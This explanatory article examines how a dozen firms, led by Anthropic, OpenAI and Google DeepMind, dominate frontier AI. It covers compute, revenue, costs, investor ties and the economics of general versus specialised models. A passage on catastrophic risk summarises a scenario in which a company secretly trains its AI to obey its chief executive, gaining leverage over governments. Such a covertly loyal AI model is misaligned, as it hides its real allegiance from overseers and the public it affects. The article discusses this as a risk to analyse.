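# Concentration of AI development in a few firms and the pressure toward general-purpose systems

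## What is claimed about the firms that build frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. As of December 2026, a dozen or so companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build systems at or near that level, and three American ones (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) lead. They sell much the same product, a large model that writes text and software, answers questions, analyses images and operates a computer. Many other companies' products run on these models. Critics object to how few of these firms there are, how hard they compete and what they are trying to build.

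In the strongest form of their argument, critics say that a handful of firms control the models on which a growing share of other software depends. They argue that each firm expects a rival to overtake it within months, so it releases models sooner and tests them less than it would without competitors. Most of the firms' leaders also say they want AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. According to the critics, both the competition and this ambition lead the firms to make their models more general every year. They add that because these firms hold most of the chips, money and experienced researchers, their decisions largely determine what other researchers study and what customers can buy, without any public vote.

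In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres mainly objects that AI companies are imposing a dangerous technology on a public that never agreed to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, says five companies control foundation models and predicts that such concentration will be almost impossible to undo. The heads of two leading firms have voiced related worries while continuing to build these systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman fears that control of AI could end up in too few hands, as Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei is uncomfortable with a concentration of power that came about "overnight" and by accident, as Angelo reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026).

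The argument has five links:

1. Few firms work at the frontier.
2. Those firms compete with one another.
3. They share an aim, artificial general intelligence.
4. Competition and that aim push them to build ever more general systems.
5. They thereby steer AI research and AI products.

These claims should be kept apart, because evidence for one often doesn't support the next. Even the first depends on which developers count as frontier. In contrast to the figure of five companies, the *International AI Safety Report* gives examples of language systems from twelve developers, including Swiss, French, Canadian and South Korean ones (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report is a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce. Most of the twelve developers are not at the very front.

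Competition can be strong even among a small number of firms. The economist Jason Furman, quoted in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?*, calls the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive". *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, concedes that the industry has few players but finds it highly innovative. It argues that a little market power may even help, since the prospect of profit funds innovation. One can therefore accept the first two links and still be optimistic from an antitrust standpoint, but the same rivalry alarms safety researchers.

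Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues charged in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the firms share an ideology. Segal reports something much weaker in *The AI Balance of Power*, which is that many leaders of frontier labs expect "scaling laws" to keep holding. These laws are the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and size.

The fourth link might hold even if the third were false. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025), a paper in favour of combining many expert models, argues that users get into the habit of going to a single do-everything interface and so never find specialised models that are better in their niches. This mechanism is purely commercial and doesn't require anyone to believe in general intelligence. The fifth link is probably the hardest to test, because it depends on what researchers and customers would have chosen if the large firms had chosen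 differently.

### The terms of the debate

A frontier developer is a firm whose best models are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one. The status is relative, so a firm can lose it without its models getting worse.

A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. ChatGPT, for example, drafts contracts, debugs code and plans holidays. A specialised system does one task or works in one domain. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is a contested example. Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to neighbouring problems such as how proteins interact. But the critics care about the difference between a model for nearly any office task and a model for one field, and by that measure AlphaFold 3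 is specialised.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and Bengio and colleagues set the bar at all or almost all cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that could replace a lawyer, a chemist and a programmer equally well. The definition has financial consequences. Under an October 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that an independent panel verifies as AGI, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

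A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, and developers build many products on it. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a foundation model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Compute means the chips and processing time needed to train and run models. Bengio and colleagues write that the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

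The developer of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on the developer's servers.

### The firms and their owners

These are the main developers as of December 2026. The first three are ahead of the others.

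| Developer | What it builds | Who owns or funds it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models | Public shareholders, Amazon and Google; the co-founders keep control |
| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has control; Microsoft, Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia are investors |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini models, AlphaFold | Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Meta | Llama models, the Meta AI assistant | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
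| xAI | Grok models | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company |
| Microsoft | MAI models, the Copilot assistants | Public shareholders |
| Amazon | Nova models | Public shareholders |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek open-weight models | Grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen models | Public shareholders |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi models | Private investors, Alibaba among them |
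| Z.ai (China) | GLM models | Public shareholders; it began at Tsinghua University |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao models | Private investors and its founder |
| Tencent (China) | Hunyuan models | Public shareholders |

Some firms that build frontier AI own shares in their competitors and do business with them. When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Neither stake carries a vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share. But Amazon and Google also rent chips to Anthropic, resell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and sell rival models. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners,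 and competitors".

OpenAI has similar ties. Its 2025 restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation in control of the business, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Microsoft held 27% after the restructuring, though later funding rounds have probably diluted its share. OpenAI announced the largest of those rounds in February 2026 in *Scaling AI for everyone*, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. By November, OpenAI had reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

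Amazon therefore gains whether Claude or ChatGPT does better, and it also has its own Nova models. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets such stakes as hedges by large technology companies against the failure of their own AI work, and suspects that they stay below a controlling share only to avoid regulators' attention, though this is hard to check. The stakes mean that frontier AI has fewer independent financial interests behind it than the table might suggest, but they do not show that the developers compete less with one another.

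### How an industry structure could become a catastrophic risk

Researchers see three ways in which the concentration of AI development in a few firms could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Concentrated industries are common, but few people consider the market for large aircraft, for example, a threat to civilisation.

Competition may make firms less cautious. A firm that holds a model back for another month of safety tests loses customers, while much of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a stricter version of the argument, in which racing means ranking risk reduction below arriving first, so a race makes catastrophe more likely. The paper adds that good technical safety work would not fully remove this danger, because people could still misuse an AI that does exactly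 what they want.

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how one firm could come to rival a state in power. Cotra writes that the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years, so a lead matters little today. If AI took over most AI research, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months would put one firm's system far ahead of its rivals'. Police and armies would then need the leader's AI to defend themselves, even against that same AI. A company that had secretly trained its AI to obey its chief executive would have enormous power over a government that relied on that system.

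In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Nonplus acknowledges that these are mostly gut estimates, but they suggest that arguments that look only at companies are incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration by itself does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

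The remaining danger, called monoculture after the farming of a single crop, can arise even when firms are neither reckless nor ambitious. If a hospital, a bank and a school buy different products that run on the same model, a flaw in the model is a flaw in all three products. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, most of them American or Chinese, already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. Buying from a second supplier may help less than hoped, because separately developed models show signs of processing information in similar ways.

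Reducing one of these dangers can make another worse. Keeping several firms at a similar level would stop any one of them from dominating, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each firm less room for safety work. Spreading the technology much more widely would weaken the large firms but make dangerous uses harder to monitor.

### Two explanations for the same trend

People who agree on all the facts so far can still disagree about why the industry looks like this.

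One explanation is that market forces tend to favor a few large firms selling general systems. Training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so a firm's average cost falls as it grows (economies of scale). One model that serves both lawyers and programmers may also be cheaper than two separate ones (economies of scope), and customers may prefer to learn one tool rather than several. On this view, the founders' beliefs hardly matter, because other people in their position would have built much the same thing.

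The other explanation is deliberate choice. People who believed that scaling would lead to general intelligence founded or funded several of these firms and put their money into ever larger general models. They could have backed specialised tools, or systems designed to assist people rather than match them. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* links the two explanations. It describes cloud companies committing trillions of dollars to data centres on the grounds that AI must scale, a need that many people tie to the quest for AGI.

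Which explanation is right affects how the trend could be changed. If markets produced it, a change of leadership at the firms would alter little, and governments would have to change costs or rules. If beliefs produced it, other founders, investors or public research programmes could have taken another path, and perhaps still can. Beliefs may also have started the trend and market forces sustained it, since an early choice by a few people becomes a market force once suppliers and customers have adapted to it and data centres have been built for it.

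## How few firms are at the frontier, and what keeps the number small?

The number of frontier firms depends on the measure. Three companies have recently been at or near the top in capability, and two sell so much that some analysts call them a duopoly. Five companies own most of the AI chips, and of those only Google also makes one of the three leading model families.

### Capability, revenue, usage and compute

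Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had been to the lead since February. Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to a later issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

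A strict count on that day gives one frontier developer, and a count that allows an eight-point gap gives three. But eight points is also the average gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models on this scale, according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software. An allowance wide enough to include Google would therefore often include a Chinese developer too. Mozilla also looked at a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the top four models on September 1 were closed and the next four were open-weight.

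Revenue has shifted faster. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Google followed with 7%, and Anthropic was too small to appear separately. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its latest sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it had passed $65 billion by August and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly. Most of the money still seems to go to very few firms, but one of them, Anthropic, was a minor seller less than three years ago.

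Usage looks less concentrated than revenue, because a lot of it is cheap. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). Cloutier and colleagues point out that this is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because it uses a spring figure for OpenAI and a summer one for Fireworks, and leaves out ChatGPT. Still, looking only at revenue would miss a large part of usage.

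Ranking companies by how much compute they own gives yet another list. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest probably runs less advanced language models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and models for images, biology and robotics.

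The leaders' share is likely to grow. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two firms together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. OpenAI's compute grew about that fast through 2025. Nobody knows whether chip makers and investors could sustain that pace.

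### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Squaring makes large firms count for more. In a market where four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example.

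The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. If a merger in such a market would raise the index by more than 100 points, the authorities presume that it would harm competition. The threshold applies only to mergers, so a firm that grows just by winning customers can push an industry far beyond it without breaking any law.

For the revenue shares of late 2023, the three named sellers contribute 39² + 30² + 7² = 2,470 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The remaining 24% of the market adds at most about 150 points if no other seller was larger than Google. But OpenAI and Microsoft were partners, both selling GPT-4, and counting them as one supplier with 69% of the market nearly doubles the index, to at least 4,810. The market was highly concentrated either way.

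Data on compute ownership allow a more recent but rough calculation. Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and Meta about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle must then together hold about 36%. Depending on how they split that 36%, the index for ownership is somewhere between 1,150 and 1,600, below the threshold.

The result is different for the compute that the five best-equipped developers use. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google DeepMind had about 31% of the five firms' total at the end of 2025, OpenAI 28%, Anthropic 16%, Meta 15% and xAI 10%. These shares give an index of about 2,300. Measured against all AI compute in operation, the same five firms contribute only about 340 points. The market can therefore look concentrated or not, depending on whether a frontier model competes only with other frontier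 models or with everything else that runs on AI chips. A customer with a hard programming task may have only two or three options, while one who wants to sort emails has dozens.

### Fixed costs and the room for competitors

Korinek and Vipra had to rewrite their paper because the market changed so much after they circulated the first draft in September 2023. At that time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users see two answers and vote for the better one. The top four models were close together. OpenAI's best would beat second-placed Google's about 55% of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58%. Third-placed xAI released its model only 17 months after Elon Musk founded the company.

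Prices also fell. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading firms' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. If competition stayed that fierce, they write, there would be little reason to worry about concentration.

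They worry anyway, because such prices leave nothing to pay for training. A developer pays a large sum to train a model before it sells anything, a smaller sum to adapt the model to each use, and then a low cost for each answer. In simplified form, the average cost of a unit sold is

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost of building the model, q is the number of units sold and c is the cost of serving one more unit. Take an invented example in which F is $5 billion, a unit is a million tokens and c is $1. A firm that sells one billion units has an average cost of $5 + $1 = $6. A firm that sells ten billion has an average cost of $0.50 + $1 = $1.50. At a price of $2 the larger firm makes a profit and the smaller one loses $4 on every unit, even if its model is just as good and its engineers are just as efficient.

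The same reasoning gives a rough limit on the number of competitors. Suppose n equal firms share a market of Q units at price p. Each firm earns (p − c) × Q/n above its running costs, which must cover the training cost F, so n can be at most (p − c) × Q/F. In the invented example, a market of 20 billion units at $2 has room for ($2 − $1) × 20 billion / $5 billion = 4 firms. If the training cost triples and nothing else changes, there is room for only one firm, but if sales triple too, there is room for four again.

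The future number of firms therefore depends on whether demand keeps pace with costs. Over 15 years, the compute used in leading training runs grew about fourfold a year and spending on it about threefold, according to figures that Korinek and Vipra cite. They consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. Since then, demand has kept up at the leading firms. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, while OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending to $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Some of that compute serves customers, so the spending is not all fixed cost. But every firm that wants to stay at the frontier faces the rising cost, even if it wins few customers.

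An earlier version of the paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), put more stress on these costs and described forces pointing towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. The later version keeps the cost argument and covers other factors that might tip the market to one winner, as happened with many online platforms after years of losses. Network effects are weak here, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Economies of scope favour large firms, and so does inertia, because people tend to stay with a tool they know.

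Korinek and Vipra add that the developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one sooner, a feedback that online platforms did not have and that also drives Cotra's scenario. They think this could let one firm pull away as long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. Sixteen firms overtook the original GPT-4, so this feedback was not decisive in 2024, when AI did much less of the research.

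### Chips, researchers and data

Money alone doesn't get a newcomer to the frontier, because some of what it needs, such as chips, is scarce. Korinek and Vipra cite a bank's estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Its four or five largest customers have since accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI. Google depends on Nvidia less than its rivals do, because about three quarters of its compute runs on chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies, which face American export controls, owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies.

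Compute also attracts researchers, who want to work where they can run large experiments and learn from colleagues who have already trained a leading model. A new firm therefore has to hire from the leaders and pay extra to get people to move. Universities lose researchers too. According to Korinek and Vipra, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

When a smaller developer runs short of money, a large company may hire its staff without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. These deals left the industry with three fewer independent developers. Korinek and Vipra call them "acquisitions-by-proxy" and think the rising cost of training contributed to them.

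Data gives the incumbents a smaller advantage than one might expect. Google can train on YouTube and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while more and more of the web is closed to outsiders. Korinek and Vipra cite a count in which about 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. But data from a model's own users is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from users can even benefit a firm that is behind, provided that each extra batch of data is worth much less than the last. Developers can also use existing models to generate training data, so a shortage of data becomes a need for more compute.

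Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that control of data and compute matters more than talent or clever model designs. The economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj take a similar view from the history of innovation. Ideas about how to build models spread easily, so an inventor often can't keep them exclusive. The profit then goes to whoever controls the complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs to turn an idea into a product, such as computing infrastructure. Incumbents own many of these assets and can restrict access to them, so the three economists expect a concentrated market. Gans, discussing their paper, thinks some firm will inevitably "win" the AI economy, and that people are concerned because the winner may be a company that is already large.

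Anthropic's rise partly fits this prediction. The new company overtook far richer ones on capability, but it did so using chips rented from Amazon and Google.

### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, opened an inquiry into three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue, and rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to change supplier, restrict other firms' access to chips and engineers, and give investors confidential information that competitors lack.

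Vertical integration, in which one firm owns or controls several stages of supply, has both risks and benefits. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, examine how a company that is strong at one stage could extend its power to the next. A cloud company might favour its own models when chips are scarce, or build them into office software that customers already use. But a firm that makes its own chips and models avoids paying another firm's profit margin at each stage, and Korinek and Vipra expect this to lower prices for customers in some cases.

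The danger in their main example has eased since 2024. Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models, so it could have used its position to "strangle" OpenAI. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI did not amount to a merger it could investigate. OpenAI has since added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as suppliers. Anthropic also widened its choice of suppliers in 2026, when it agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of another from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

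No single cloud company can now cut off either developer as easily as before. But developers need chip owners as a group as much as ever, and several competing developers pay some of the same owners. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its investors not to fund its rivals. By February 2026, it was taking money from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

*Coopting Disruption* (2024) argues that such partnerships harm competition and innovation in the long run, even when customers benefit at first. A start-up that depends on an incumbent tends to improve the incumbent's existing products instead of building something that could threaten them. The argument is plausible for Inflection, whose staff went to work for Microsoft, but harder to apply to OpenAI, which took Microsoft's money and then became a serious competitor to Microsoft. Without that money, OpenAI might have stayed independent,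 or it might never have been able to afford GPT-4.

### How followers catch up

The fixed-cost argument is about the cost of being first. Matching a level that another firm has already reached is usually much cheaper, because researchers find more efficient methods, chips improve, and a follower doesn't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments.

The best-known case is DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research, salaries and chip purchases, so starting a competitor would cost far more. Still, it suggested that a firm outside the small group of leaders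 could come close to them on a much smaller budget. Investors reacted by selling Nvidia shares, and the company's market value fell by almost $600 billion in one day.

Cloutier and colleagues write that, in hindsight, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. But they say two Chinese open-weight models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If they are right, DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that followers could catch up on tests, but the followers took another year and a half to become a commercial threat.

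Distillation helps followers too. A developer trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which is cheaper than discovering the same abilities itself. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. But a firm that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, so the method makes it easier to catch up than to take the lead. It also gives the leaders less reason to spend, since their competitors soon benefit from part of what they pay for.

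For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind in 2024. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

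The gap is longer for some dangerous abilities. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

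A three-month lead may offer little protection to a firm that spends tens of billions of dollars on compute. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much. Buyers who don't need the best model have good reason to switch, and common technical standards make switching easier for business customers. Korinek and Vipra point out that flat monthly subscriptions make switching harder for individuals, who rarely want to pay for two.

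Anthropic's revenue multiplied even though good, cheaper models were available at the time. Many customers evidently pay more for the best model, at least for programming, where a small improvement can save an expensive engineer's time. As long as they do, a firm can earn a great deal in the few months before others catch up, but it then has to train a better model to keep doing so.

Open-weight models also spread the use of AI more widely than the ability to develop it. Thousands of companies can run Kimi or Ergo, but Alibaba backs Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and Ergo comes from Amazon. Counting open-weight developers makes the field look larger and more international, but few of them are small firms without a wealthy backer.

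### Four possible markets, and a crash

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) treats the market's structure as unsettled and lays out four scenarios that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Makers and distributors of applications |
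| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only the general-purpose ones | Little | Firms with their own data and deep roots in an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The few firms that can afford the frontier |

According to Gahntz, the high valuations of frontier developers make sense only in the Big AI scenario, where they can expect to profit as a small group without serious competitors. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios. Present conditions seem to lie between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Leading models still differ enough for customers to pay more for the best, but the differences rarely last more than a few months, and the cost of staying ahead keeps rising.

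Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) leans towards the "Brent Crude AI" scenario. It argues that as models become more alike, small advantages in intelligence matter less than scale, distribution and access to finance. The market would come to resemble cloud computing, where several firms can succeed, but only if they can keep investing enormous sums. Competition between models would then do little to reduce concentration among the companies that own the data centres.

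All these scenarios assume that someone keeps paying for the data centres. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that if investors stopped, a collapse like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A company with large profits from advertising or cloud services can survive several years of losses on AI, while one that depends on new investment for each generation of models may have to sell. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, likewise argues that their wealth lets them withstand short-term losses and profit later. By this reasoning, Google would be safer in a crash than OpenAI or Anthropic, whichever has the most capable models.

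Earlier crashes also left behind assets that others could use. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom with the rush to lay fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply while the original investors take the losses. The new owners might then rent out compute at low prices, which would help small developers. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is less hopeful, because the companies that own the infrastructure can now charge the developers who depend on it, and consolidation after a crash could strengthen their position. Open-weight models might be the exception, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it even if its developer goes bankrupt.

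## Why do developers build general systems rather than specialised ones?

Most of the work customers pay AI companies to do draws on the same few abilities, such as reading, writing, reasoning and programming. The main reason to build a general system is that a developer can build those abilities once and sell them in every industry. Specialised systems do best on tasks like predicting protein structures, which need little of this shared ability and a lot of something else. In fields like finance and medicine, which need both, general systems have done better in some recent tests and specialised systems in others.

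### Transfer and the bitter lesson

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text and adjusting its parameters after each error. Contracts, chemistry papers and computer programs contain different facts, but predicting any of them takes some of the same skills, such as following grammar and keeping track of what a word refers to. A model that learns these skills from one kind of text can use them on the others, which researchers call transfer. Transfer helps most where data are scarce, because a model that already has these skills needs only a few examples of a new task.

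OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 how useful a general system could be. It had 175 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and could learn a task from a few examples in the user's prompt (Wu, İrsoy et al., *BloombergGPT*, 2023). Until then, a company that wanted to sort complaints and summarise reports would typically have trained a separate model for each task.

Another argument for general systems comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The machine that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same pattern occurred in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical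 methods overtook systems with hand-written knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. Building in that knowledge helps at first, but within a few years much more compute becomes available, and the hand-built parts stop helping or get in the way. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as compute grows.

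Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about general *methods*, although people often cite it in favour of general-purpose systems. One of his examples, the machine that beat Kasparov, could only play chess. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson and still argue for specialists. They write that as compute grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

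General methods lead to general systems partly because few single fields have enough data. The methods improve with more data, so they favour whoever has the most. When Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, trained its own model, it assembled perhaps the largest dataset for any one field. Of the 363 billion tokens, 298 billion came from web pages and only about 5 billion from Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis. The company then added 345 billion tokens of general text, so almost half the training data for this well-known specialised model had no particular connection with finance.

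### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance, in March 2023. Wu and colleagues reasoned that a general model could serve many of the company's needs, but that most of its applications were in finance, where existing evidence suggested that general models could not replace specialised ones. BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, a general model three and a half times its size, on each of five public tests of financial language.

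Its lead over general models did not last long. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same tests. The scores below are out of 100, and the last column is for a much smaller model that researchers had trained for that one task.

| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
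| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Judging whether a news sentence is good or bad for investors | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tests, two of them by more than 30 points. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's greater size may explain the results. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training BloombergGPT cost $2.67 million, while Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

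The comparison therefore doesn't show that a general model is better at finance than a specialised one of the same size, and BloombergGPT's win over BLOOM suggests that the specialised one is better. But OpenAI could expect customers from every industry to help pay for GPT-4, while the developer of a model for one industry has to justify its cost within that industry.

One small model beat GPT-4 by nine points on headlines, and another beat it by 26 on finding names, but these models were brittle. The model that scored 83 at finding names had trained on very similar agreements, and the same kind of model scored 17 after training on unrelated text. GPT-4 was usable on all five tests without such training.

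Bloomberg also had private tests closer to its business. When it asked models to judge whether a news story was good for a company's shares, BloombergGPT scored 80 and the best of three general models scored 21. Li and colleagues used only public datasets, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 would also have beaten BloombergGPT on the private tests. BloombergGPT may have been more useful to Bloomberg than the table suggests.

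### Recent comparisons in finance and medicine

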